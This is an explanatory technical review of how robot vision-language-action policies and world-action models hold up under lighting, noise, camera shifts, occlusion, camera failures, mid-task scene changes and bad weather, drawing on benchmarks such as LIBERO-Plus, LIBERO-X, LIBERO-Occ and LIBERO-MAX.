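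Each single disturbance and each pair was tested in 2,000 trials, using a narrower selection of perturbations. Here OpenVLA-OFT scored 82.1% under changed lighting and 71.5% under noise, so the correct prediction for the pair is 60.5%, not 68%. The measured rate was 54.0%, which gives $\Delta\approx-0.007$. The table makes the same comparison for several pairs, using 97.1% as the success rate without disturbances.

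| Pair | Predicted | Measured | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and noise | 60.5% | 54.00% | −6.5 |
| Light and background | 72.5% | 67.10% | −5.4 |
| Light and moved camera | 48.4% | 39.65% | −8.8 |
| Noise and background | 63.1% | 51.05% | −12.1 |
| Background and moved camera | 50.6% | 37.70% | −12.9 |
| Moved camera and new starting pose | 23.1% | 19.05% | −4.0 |

All 15 possible pairs fell short of the prediction, by 3 to 13 points, and 12 of the shortfalls were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The three exceptions paired light with a new background, layout or starting pose. Only five pairs, not including light with noise, remain significant under a stricter threshold that allows for 15 tests. Still, it would be surprising for every pair to fall short if disturbances did not interact.

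Fei and colleagues suggest that the disturbances become entangled in the network's internal representation of the scene. A simpler possible explanation is that two disturbances, each harmless alone, together push the gripper beyond the small position error a grip can tolerate. Either way, someone who tests a robot separately in poor light and with a blurred camera will probably overestimate how well it copes with both at once. This evidence comes from one 2025 model, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

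### Scores in late 2026

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang et al., September 2026) compares six released VLAs and WAMs on LIBERO-Plus. The tasks are the usual simulated household tasks, and "Industrial" refers to the companies behind several of the models. On average, the six systems scored 95.4% under changed lighting, but 58.3% with a moved camera and 60.4% with a new starting pose.

The six systems score nearly the same on standard LIBERO but differ widely in robustness, with averages over six kinds of perturbation (all except wording) ranging from 70.7% to 85.3%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average on standard LIBERO but ranked fifth in robustness. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six sets of runs close enough to the official procedure for a strict ranking, but those three cover the full 14.6-point range.

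Other recent papers report similar scores under changed light. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MCF-Proto, a model that describes each movement in a coordinate system it computes from the current image. It scored 98.3% under changed light and 97.7% on standard LIBERO, so the change caused no measurable loss. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 solved 1,084 of the 1,142 light variants. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes light and background as nearly saturated, with little room left for improvement.

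This is not true of every new policy. PLaW-VLA (*PLaW-VLA*, 2026) does well under changed light but poorly under noise, and Leap-VLA (Yang, Shen and colleagues, *Leap-VLA*, 2026) has the opposite problem. The table also includes a WAM (Fan, Liu and colleagues, *ResWAM*, 2026) that predicts only how the scene will change, not the whole future image. None of these models had trained on LIBERO-Plus data. Scores are in per cent.

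| Model | Light | Background | Noise | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| Six systems, average (September 2026) | 95.4 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| PLaW-VLA (October 2026) | 93.1 | 93.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 73.5 |
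| ResWAM (November 2026) | 97.7 | 98.3 | 85.6 | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| Leap-VLA (November 2026) | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 68.4 |

Leap-VLA is an exception. Its fast visual encoder learned from robot video to estimate motion and depth, and Yang, Shen and colleagues expected this geometric information to hold up when light and texture changed. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, it led comparable models when cameras were moved or noise was added, but trailed the best of them by 35 to 40 points when lighting or background changed. They attribute the gap to overfitting to the brightness and colours of the training images.

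Noise also remains difficult for some WAMs. In tests by Fan and colleagues, Fast-WAM scored 37.7% under noise and Motus 26.2%. They argue that learning to predict complete future images makes a model depend on the background and fine pixel detail. But Cosmos Policy, which also builds on a video model, scored 75.6% in the same table, so predicting video can't be the only cause.

Policies may be improving faster on new starting poses than on changed camera viewpoints. *ΔWAM* (2026), which reports 87.8% over the whole benchmark, lists new starting poses among its clearest gains and says viewpoint changes remain unresolved. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% overall but only 58.1% with a moved camera, though fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data raised the moved-camera score to 95.4%. Progress on poses is also uneven. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026) scored 53.8% with new starting poses, compared with 96.9%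 under changed light.

#### The same model, 20 points apart

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Fan and colleagues report 65.8% for π0.5 over the whole benchmark, while *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports 85.7%. The scores are close for light, at 92.8% and 96.9%, but not for noise, at 48.0% and 89.7%. Both sets of scores are for π0.5 without LIBERO-Plus training. The difference presumably comes from the fine-tuned version of the model or the details of the test, such as how the software prepares the images.

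Wang and colleagues ran π0.5 themselves and got results close to the higher figures, including 87.1% under noise, which suggests that the lower figures understate what the model can do. The typical reported lead of a new model, about one or two points, is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in its competitors' scores. ResWAM leads the next-best model in its table by 1.6 points, but π0.5 would have been ahead of both with its higher score.

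#### "Light" does not include the dark

The high scores for light also apply to only some lighting changes. π0.5 scores well above 90% on the light variants of LIBERO-Plus, but only about 60% in the simulated low light of Liu and colleagues, also on LIBERO tasks. Most of the difference is probably due to how the two tests change the light. A policy that copes with a reddish lamp, a moved lamp or missing shadows may still fail when the image becomes dark and grainy.

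### LIBERO-X and the limits of familiar scenes

LIBERO-Plus keeps LIBERO's tasks, and the models it tests have usually been trained on LIBERO's demonstrations. Many of those demonstrations are nearly identical, so a policy can do well by memorising where things are. Fei and colleagues found signs of this. Success fell much more when they moved the target object than when they added distracting objects. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, models usually still picked up the original one.

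Some of the apparent robustness to light and backgrounds could therefore come from memory. If a policy has learned that the bowl is always in roughly the same place, it needs little detail from the image to find it, so a change of colour does little harm. Success falls to near zero with black images, which rules out pure memorisation, but the policies could still rely heavily on memory.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, tried to remove this shortcut. They recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, with several tasks in each scene, and fine-tuned five models on them. Their test has five levels, and each adds a difficulty to the ones before:

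1. small shifts in the objects' positions
2. larger shifts
3. rearranged scenes, for example with the target and another object swapped
4. objects with new colours, textures and sizes, including unfamiliar objects
5. reworded instructions

The success rate of the best model, π0.5, fell from 65.2% at the first level to 18.0% at the fifth, and the average for all five models fell from 39.4% to 8.2%. These rates are low partly because the test allows only 1.1 times as long as a person needs, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that success stopped improving once the limit exceeded about 1.3 times.

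Rearranging the scene lowered the success rate most, by 12.7 percentage points, while new-looking objects lowered it by only 5.5. But few successes were left by the time the objects changed. Rearrangement removed 43% of the successes remaining at its stage, and the new objects removed 32% of those remaining at theirs, so appearance matters more than the percentage-point drops suggest.

LIBERO-X shows that π0.5, which scores around 97% on standard LIBERO, fails a third of the time after small shifts of position when the scenes and tasks are more varied. LIBERO-X doesn't change the light, add noise or move the camera, so it can't confirm or refute the high scores for light. None of these tests combines such varied scenes with changed light, but the results for pairs of disturbances suggest that the combination would be harder than either alone.

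### What simulated scores cannot show

The categories of LIBERO-Plus have no common scale of severity. *RoboSeed* cautions that they differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing them does not establish causes. Moving the camera far around the table is a drastic change, and no amount of coloured light is obviously equivalent to it. The finding that cameras matter more than light therefore depends partly on the settings that Fei and colleagues chose. Their choice is reasonable, and the real-robot results of Liao and colleagues point the same way, but a small camera shift could still do less harm than very poor lighting.

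The scores are not estimates of how often a robot will fail in a particular home or factory, because Fei and colleagues deliberately removed many of the easy variants and nobody knows how often the remaining ones occur in practice.

As in other simulated tests, the images are less realistic because they lack automatic exposure and sensor grain. Each disturbance also normally lasts for the whole rollout, whereas in a real room someone may switch off a lamp while the arm is moving.

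The largest gap for safety is that LIBERO-Plus records only whether the task succeeded. In one failure that Fei and colleagues illustrate, an arm hits a distracting object because it doesn't rotate to avoid it. The benchmark counts this like any other failure. Wang and colleagues state that their scores must not be used to justify running a physical robot unsupervised, because the scores leave out how hard the robot hits things, how close people are, and whether it recovers from a failure.

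## What happens when a camera is blocked or the scene changes during a task?

The simulated tests described so far introduce each disturbance before the arm moves and then keep it unchanged. A robot at work will more often start with a clear view and lose it later, when someone reaches across the table or a cable comes loose. How much performance suffers depends mainly on which camera loses its view and on whether the policy then receives a black image or an old one, which is usually worse.

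### Hidden, black and frozen images

When a camera is partly blocked, the rest of its image is still correct and up to date. A box may hide a mug from the scene camera while the wrist camera can still see it. The robot's own arm also blocks the view, but it did so in the demonstrations too, so the policy had a chance to learn to handle it. A person's hand blocks the view intermittently. Dirt on a lens covers the same patch of every image, and on a wrist camera the area it hides moves with the gripper.

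In a blackout, the whole image is black, for instance because a hand covers the lens. An image freezes when the camera or its connection stops delivering new pictures and the software keeps passing on the last one. A frozen image can be sharp and well lit, with nothing in it to show that it is out of date.

### What clutter costs

To measure partial occlusion, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, added objects to LIBERO scenes on the line between the scene camera and something the robot needs to find. In 900 of their 2,000 tasks the clutter hides the object to pick up, in 750 it hides the destination, and in 350 it hides both. They define severity as the share of the target's area that disappears from the image:

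$$S_{\text{occ}}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

The researchers discarded scenes in which the target was almost completely out of view. They also replayed the original human demonstration in every new scene and kept only the scenes where those movements still completed the task, so the clutter in the remaining scenes doesn't make the task physically impossible.

The table shows success rates in per cent for policies that used only the scene camera.

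| Model | Standard scenes | With clutter | With clutter, long tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.25 | 57.10 | 21.20 |
| π0 | 89.25 | 49.30 | 16.40 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.75 | 47.95 | 23.40 |
| OpenVLA | 92.65 | 40.65 | 20.40 |
| π0.5 | 90.00 | 40.55 | 19.00 |

A wrist camera added 2.2 to 8.3 points in standard scenes and 22.1 to 45.5 points in cluttered ones. It adds little unless something blocks the other camera's view. The extra objects may also distract the policies, but the large gain from a second view suggests that most of the loss in cluttered scenes comes from blocked views.

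Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the missing wrist image from the scene image before it chooses a movement. It succeeded in 65.05% of the cluttered rollouts, compared with 74.00% with a real wrist camera. The generated image is a guess about what lies behind the box, so it may fail to show an unexpected hand there.

*Mind-VLA* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict three views of the complete target object. On real-robot tasks with a partly hidden target, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 28% for a matched model that had learned the geometry of the whole scene. A model can apparently learn to fill in the hidden part of an object, though this one still failed nearly half the time.

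Artificial patches laid over the image do much less harm. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered parts of both cameras' images on LIBERO in a paper also called *RobustVLA*, which is unrelated to the one by Guo and colleagues. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 95.2% of the time, π0 88.3% and OpenVLA 75.5%. A patch may miss the target, whereas Li and colleagues put their clutter where it would hide something important.

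### The claim that occlusion hardly matters

According to *RoboChallenge*, changed backgrounds and occlusion do not hamper current VLAs. This appears to contradict the performance losses in cluttered scenes, but the evidence is a small demonstration. The researchers took the input from one moment of a typical run, altered or corrupted the images by hand, and found that the models' predicted movements hardly changed.

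The demonstration shows that the models were insensitive to those alterations at that moment, which fits the results with artificial patches. It can't show how often a robot would succeed with its view blocked, because small deviations can compound over a rollout. The moment also matters, since an error that an arm can tolerate in mid-air would make it miss a handle if it happened two seconds later.

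A policy that predicts the same movement when something covers the target may be relying on memorised positions, in which case it will fail if the target has moved.

*RoboChallenge* also provides some evidence from complete rollouts. Five of its 30 tasks require more than one camera, and the average success rate on these was 21%, against 22% for all tasks. The researchers were surprised that these tasks, which require combining views, were not noticeably harder. But the five tasks also differ from the rest in other ways, and nobody ran the same task with and without a blocked view.

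### When one of two cameras fails

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested complete failures of one camera. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, an earlier VLA from Nvidia, on LIBERO, with and without proprioception. They then either blacked out one camera's image or froze it at the moment the fault began, while the other camera worked normally. The table gives success rates in per cent for faults that lasted from the start of the rollout, each based on 450 rollouts.

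| Policy | No fault | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1 | 28.9 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without | 94.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7 | 51.6 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without | 97.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Losing the wrist camera was worse than losing the scene camera, and freezing a camera's image was worse than blacking it out. To see how much each camera contributes, Suh and colleagues moved the target by 3 centimetres in only one camera's image and measured how far the predicted movement shifted towards the new position. With the gripper within 6 centimetres of the target, π0.5 typically made 87% of the full correction when only the wrist image showed the change, and 3% when only the scene image did. At 24 to 40 centimetres from the target, the figures were 61% and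 38%.

Another test erased all the objects from one camera's image but left the robot visible. When the objects were missing from the wrist image, π0.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time and GR00T never succeeded, although the scene camera still showed everything. When the objects were missing from the scene image instead, π0.5 succeeded 42.0% of the time and GR00T 82.7%.

A scene camera alone can be enough for tasks like these, since the policies that Li and colleagues trained with only that camera succeed about 90% of the time in standard scenes. The failures therefore seem to come from what the two-camera policies learned. During training they always had a wrist image for the last few centimetres, so training never required them to use the scene image for that part.

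### Why a frozen image misleads gradually

A frozen camera image is correct at first but becomes outdated as the arm moves, so the policy keeps outputting movements for an earlier situation.

Suh and colleagues measured this by comparing the direction of each commanded movement $a$ with the direction $b$ of the command at the same step of a matching rollout without a fault:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

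This measure is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With a frozen wrist image, the typical value for π0.5 fell from 1.00 over the first 20 steps (one second) to −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds. For GR00T, it fell from 0.99 to 0.07. With a black wrist image, the values in the later period were still 0.74 for π0.5 and 0.76 for GR00T.

A frozen image is also the clearest example of why a single output is not enough to judge robustness. It barely changes the commands in the first second, but the rollout then nearly always fails.

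The two faults also have very different physical effects. The next table shows these effects for π0.5 with proprioception when the fault is present from the start. Each row gives percentages of 150 rollouts.

| Fault | Success | Moved another object | Sustained high force | Joint above speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
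| Wrist black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

"Moved another object" means an object other than the target was more than 2 centimetres from its place for at least six steps. "Sustained high force" means more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, for at least a quarter of a second. GR00T showed the same pattern with wrist-camera faults. Sustained high force occurred in 3.3% of rollouts when the image was blacked out and 28.0% when it froze, while excessive joint speed occurred in 3.3% and 82.0%, respectively.

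Even when Suh and colleagues count only the first 105 steps of each rollout, π0.5 disturbs other objects more often with a frozen wrist image (23.3% of rollouts) than with a black one (2.0%). The cutoff matters because failed rollouts run longer than successful ones, which leaves more time for accidents.

The absolute rates are harder to interpret. The force measure includes the robot pressing on the table or on itself, and the simulator did not record which. Many real arms also limit their speed or stop when they meet strong resistance. The rates therefore indicate how violent the commands were, and a real arm would probably carry out fewer of them.

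A likely reason for the difference is that a frozen image keeps showing the target at the same distance, so the arm keeps going, while a black image shows no target to move towards. The average size of the commands fell from its normal 0.76 (in the model's own units) to 0.58 when the scene image went black, but only to 0.71 when it froze.

### Faults after the grasp, and dropped objects

The timing of a fault changes which camera matters. When the fault began just after the gripper closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 77.3% of rollouts with a black wrist image and 69.3% with a frozen one. It succeeded in 66.0% with a black scene image but only 6.7% with a frozen one. Once the gripper has closed, the arm has to carry the object to its destination, which the scene camera shows.

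The robot may also drop the object at this stage. Without any fault, π0.5 dropped it in 1.3% of rollouts and GR00T in 2.0%. These rates rose to 4.0% and 6.7% with a black wrist image, and to 2.0% and 4.0% with a frozen one. The differences between black and frozen images are small enough to be chance. Policies without proprioception showed differences too large to be chance. With a black wrist image, they dropped the object in 28.7% of rollouts for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T, compared with 6.7% for both models with a frozen one.

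Proprioception includes the position of the gripper's fingers, so a policy that receives it can detect that the gripper is closed even when the wrist image is black. Proprioception can also substitute for seeing the robot's own arm. When Suh and colleagues erased the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene image, π0.5 succeeded 63.3% of the time with proprioception and 18.7% without.

But proprioception does not include the objects' locations, and it made no difference to success when the objects were missing from the wrist image. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 disturbed other objects slightly more often with proprioception than without it (42.7% against 37.3%).

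### Ten trials on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a WidowX, a small six-joint arm, with π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations of putting a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, with each fault present from the start.

With proprioception, the robot succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, nine of ten with a black scene image, and five of ten with a frozen one. It failed every trial with either wrist-camera fault. Ten trials are too few to be sure that freezing the scene image is worse than blacking it out, but they are enough to establish that the wrist-camera faults cause failures. Without proprioception, the robot also failed all ten trials with each scene fault.

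In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something other than the block, which never happened in runs without a fault. The 90% success rate alone would not show these contacts. In simulation, frozen images tended to drive joints towards their limits, but the real arm did not do this consistently. This may be partly because its controller restricted the size of each step and the joint positions.

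### Repairs that create new contact

Suh and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to train π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the examples. The table shows success rates (%) with proprioception on one group of LIBERO tasks.

| Training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene image black in 20% | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
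| Wrist image black in 20% | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either image black, 10% each | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Without a fault, the success rate stayed between 93% and 96%. The training helps a lot when the same camera blacks out, and some of the benefit carries over when it freezes. But nobody knows in advance which camera will fail, and training for both loses most of the benefit under freezing. These figures come from only one or two training runs each, and the 53.0% is the average of 45.3% and 60.7%.

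In some conditions, the retrained robot spent more time touching objects other than the target. Without proprioception, wrist-blackout training raised success under wrist blackout from 0% to 56.0%, and the share of time in contact with these objects rose from 0.4% to 3.5%, compared with a normal figure of 2.3%. Some of the increase is harmless, because a robot that is doing its task touches more than one that is stuck, and the measure can include intended contact with whatever supports the destination.

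The result under wrist freezing is harder to excuse, because contact rose from 5.9% to 10.0% of the time while success stayed at about zero. But the same training made the joints exceed their speed limits less often, so it could look good or bad depending on which safety metric is used.

The second remedy needs no retraining. When an image is entirely black or identical to the last one, the software replaces its tokens with the average tokens of many normal images. For π0.5 with a frozen scene camera, this raised success from 6.0% to 68.0%, and the robot disturbed other objects less. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot disturbed other objects in 13.3% of rollouts, up from 6.7%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, while the policy may treat the averaged tokens as a real view and act on them.

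The replacement can also hurt performance. It lowered the success rate from 76.7% to 50.7% when the wrist camera went black around the moment of the grasp.

### Changing one thing halfway through

Many disturbances leave the camera working but change the scene or the camera angle, such as when someone moves a cup while the arm is reaching for it or bumps the tripod. Comparing ordinary rollouts with disturbed ones doesn't isolate the effect of the disturbance, because two rollouts of the same task may differ before it occurs.

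Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, solved this with pairs of rollouts. A policy first performs the task without an event while the simulator records every movement. The simulator then restores the same starting state and replays the same movements until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object. At that point it makes one change, which stays until the end, and the policy continues from there. If $Y_i^0$ and $Y_i^1$ are 1 when pair $i$ succeeds without and with the event, and 0 otherwise, the effect over $N$ pairs is

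$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_i^1-Y_i^0\right)$$

Each of fourteen policies was tested on the same 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight kinds of event. Success rates fell for all fourteen, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The rate for π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. The starting success rates are lower than on standard LIBERO because the scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, a similar test set, and many already contain a perturbation.

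SmolVLA's success rate fell the least, by 11.0 points, but this figure is misleading because SmolVLA succeeded in only 26.1% of rollouts without an event. The event turned 56.1% of those successes into failures, compared with 20.8% of MolmoAct2's, the best policy in the test.

The next table averages the effect of each event over the fourteen policies. All figures are changes in success in percentage points.

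| Event | Average | Least affected policy | Most affected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | −39.9 | −23.9 | −52.5 |
| Sensor noise begins | −29.7 | −17.3 | −67.9 |
| Destination moves | −27.9 | −13.8 | −52.4 |
| Camera shifts | −25.8 | +0.9 | −55.9 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | −11.8 | −3.5 | −26.3 |
| Obstacle appears | −4.5 | −1.8 | −8.3 |
| Colours of the image change | −4.0 | 0.0 | −24.4 |
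| Lighting changes | −1.3 | +0.7 | −7.6 |

Changing the lighting mid-task barely affects success here, which is consistent with the high LIBERO-Plus scores for light, but again the test doesn't include a real camera's exposure control. An obstacle causes only a small loss, but that doesn't show the robot avoided hitting it, because LIBERO's success check ignores collisions and Zhang and colleagues did not measure contact or any other safety outcome. Some of the loss from moving objects may be unavoidable, because automatic checks screened the new scenes but nobody has confirmed that every altered task is still possible.

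When sensor noise began during a rollout, the performance of the world-action model (WAM) Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. DiT4DiT, another WAM, lost even more percentage points. The noise event combines random speckle with black patches that cover 8% or 16% of the image, so it partly tests occlusion, and the drops can't be attributed to speckle alone.

#### Is the surprise the problem?

A mid-task change might lower success rates because it is sudden or because the new conditions are harder. To separate these effects for the camera shift, Zhang and colleagues also applied it before the robot's first movement. Success rates are percentages of 1,000 cases per policy.

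| Policy | No shift | Shifted from the start | Shifted in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three policies did better when the shift came later, presumably because the arm had already made progress with a familiar view. Most of the loss from a moved camera therefore comes from the new viewpoint, and tests that move the camera before the start don't miss a large additional effect from the change happening mid-task. In 84 cases, however, a policy succeeded both with no shift and with the shift from the start, but failed when the shift came in the middle.

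### Stale actions

Because the policy outputs actions in chunks, a robot may carry out some queued movements between an event and the next image the policy receives. Zhang and colleagues call the number of these movements "stale-action exposure".

It is easy to predict. Suppose the robot carries out $Q$ movements per image and the event is equally likely to come at any point among them. Then anything from 0 to $Q-1$ movements remain, and the average is

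$$\frac{Q-1}{2}$$

π0.5 ran with $Q=5$, which gives 2.0, and the measured average was 2.02. For Cosmos Policy, with $Q=16$, the formula gives 7.5 and the measurement was 7.47. At LIBERO's 20 movements a second, that is a little over a third of a second.

Observing more often did not eliminate the drop in success when an event occurred. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four policies on 800 of the pairs, in 18 settings altogether. In every setting, success was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with an event than without one. π0.5 lost 12.8 points when it received a new image every eight movements and 13.0 when it received one every two.

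More frequent images made some policies worse overall. When X-VLA went from 16 movements per image to two, its success rate fell from 39.2% to 10.8% in rollouts with an event and from 60.4% to 21.9% in rollouts without one, so the problem isn't specific to events. This may be because each new chunk starts a slightly different motion, and an arm whose plan changes ten times a second makes little progress. The length of X-VLA's predicted chunks also changed with the interval between images, which may have contributed.

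Fresh images also can't help a policy that handles the changed input poorly, because every new image after a camera shift has the same unfamiliar viewpoint, and every new image after noise begins is noisy. Zhang and colleagues got a modest improvement by filling in the black patches and smoothing the speckle before X-VLA received its images. Success after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with 67.0% without the noise.

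## How do rain, fog, snow and darkness affect robots outdoors?

Bad weather makes it harder for a robot to sense its surroundings, and often to brake, stay upright or hold an object. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving and simulation. There is hardly any evidence on robot-arm policies, because researchers test them mostly indoors.

### What fog does to a camera image

Fog is made of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which scatter light. Part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, while the droplets send stray daylight into the lens and lay a pale veil over the picture. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added artificial fog to driving footage with a standard scattering model, whose usual form is

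$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance, $\beta$ describes the fog's density, and $I$ is the brightness the camera records. Subtracting $A$ from both sides gives $I-A=(J-A)\,t$, so $t$ is also the fraction of the object's contrast against the fog that remains.

Visual range is conventionally the distance at which about 2% of the contrast remains. Since $e^{-3.9}\approx 0.02$, a visual range of 50 m means $\beta = 3.9/50 = 0.078$ per metre. At 10 m, $t=e^{-0.78}$, so about 46% of the contrast remains, and at 20 m about 21% does. A dark coat of brightness 50 against fog of brightness 200 would appear as 131 at 10 m and 168 at 20 m. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies image noise.

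In this fog, 92% of the contrast is left at 1 m, so an arm working at that distance would see the cup in front of it almost normally, but a person walking up from 20 m away would be faint.

### Rain, snow and night

A large raindrop falls at about 9 metres a second, so a 10-millisecond exposure records it as a streak 9 centimetres long. These streaks are thin and disappear quickly. Drops on the lens are worse, because each one bends the light and blurs the same part of every image until it runs off or dries.

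Snow hides kerbs, road markings and the edges of steps. It also reflects so much light that automatic exposure tends to darken the whole picture, including anyone standing in front of the snow.

Automatic exposure can compensate for a dim room, but nights outdoors are much darker. The ground gets roughly 10 lux under a street lamp and a few tenths of a lux under a full moon, compared with 45 lux in Cowling's darkened room. A moving robot can't just use a longer exposure, because the image would blur. At 1.5 metres a second, it travels 15 centimetres during a 100-millisecond exposure. Headlights help on a clear night, but fog droplets scatter much of their light straight back.

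### Depth cameras, lidar and radar

Some depth cameras compare two images and need visible texture to do so, which fog and snow remove. Others project an infrared pattern and measure how it falls on the scene. These work well in the dark, but direct sunlight can make the pattern undetectable.

Lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. In fog, however, each pulse has to pass through the droplets twice. If the laser light fades at the same rate as visible light, the share that survives the round trip is $t^2$, which in the example fog is 21% for an object at 10 m and about 4% at 20 m. Droplets and snowflakes also return echoes, which appear as points in empty air.

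Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as the more robust sensor but one that gives only coarse information about shape. In bad weather, a robot's sensors can therefore give conflicting readings, for example a radar echo 30 m ahead where the camera shows only grey.

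### Grip and balance

Snow on asphalt cuts the friction between tyre and road by half or more, according to Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*. With friction coefficient $\mu$, speed $v$ and gravity $g$, the braking distance on level ground is

$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

so half the friction means twice the distance. At 90 km/h a car needs about 45 m on dry asphalt ($\mu=0.7$) and 106 m on snow ($\mu=0.3$), before counting any reaction time. In fog with a visual range of 50 m, it could not stop on the snow for an obstacle that it had just detected. A delivery robot at 1.5 metres a second needs 16 and 38 centimetres. Weather that is dangerous for a fast vehicle may thus be manageable for a slow one, provided the slow one detects people at all.

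Braking and steering also share the available friction, so a vehicle that brakes hard on snow has little left for steering. Yang, Li and colleagues account for this in a simulated car's safety limits. A vision-language model classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy every two seconds, and the software tightens the limits before the car reaches the slippery part. The car completed every trial. The simulator had no built-in snow, so the researchers added the snowy surface by hand.

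A legged robot slips when a foot pushes sideways with more than $\mu$ (the coefficient of friction) times the force pressing it down, and a slip can quickly become a fall. The same limit applies to grippers. Lifting a half-kilogram bottle between two fingers requires each finger to press with about 5 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.5, and about 10 if rain halves $\mu$. A policy that learned to grip dry objects may drop wet ones even when its cameras work perfectly.

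### Rebuilding a clear picture from several sensors

Many robots carry depth or infrared sensors, but most pretrained vision models accept only ordinary colour images. In *SenseWeather*, Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this with a generative model that combines a weather-degraded colour image with depth and infrared images of the same view. The model produces one ordinary colour image, which existing vision models can use without retraining.

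The data come from five simulated sites: an island base, three docks and an oil refinery, viewed from drones and ground robots. The simulator rendered each view in clear conditions and again in severe rain, snow, dust, fog or darkness. The training set contained about 10,000 pairs from one dock. The main test used 625 views from the other four sites and from new angles at that dock.

Ke and colleagues adapted two existing image generators. Qwen-Image-Edit turns the three input images into separate groups of tokens and adds a fourth group, which starts as random numbers and gradually becomes the new image. At every step, the fourth group can use information from the other three. RealFill instead encodes the colour image and adds a correction computed from depth and infrared.

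The table shows how well five detectors found named objects. The score, AP50, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

| Image given to the detector | Grounding DINO | Florence-2 | Falcon | OmDet-Turbo | YOLO-World |
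|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather, untouched | 30.9 | 15.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| RealFill, colour only | 26.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| RealFill, all sensors | 30.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, colour only | 35.7 | 18.3 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen, all sensors | 41.1 | 20.8 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| Clear weather | 42.1 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 7.5 |

With Qwen and all sensors, Grounding DINO regained 10.2 of the 11.2 points it had lost to the weather. Ke and colleagues emphasise that the extra sensors improved results in all ten comparisons, but each comparison was with the same generator using colour alone. A robot operator would first want to know whether detectors perform better on the rebuilt image than on the untouched one. With RealFill and all sensors, only two of the five detectors did.

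The rebuilt images also helped a vision-language model answer some questions. With the images Qwen rebuilt, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL identified an indicated object 76.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% in the untouched images and 75.7% in clear ones. Its counting improved from 30.4% to 42.8%. Its ability to tell whether an object was present did not change.

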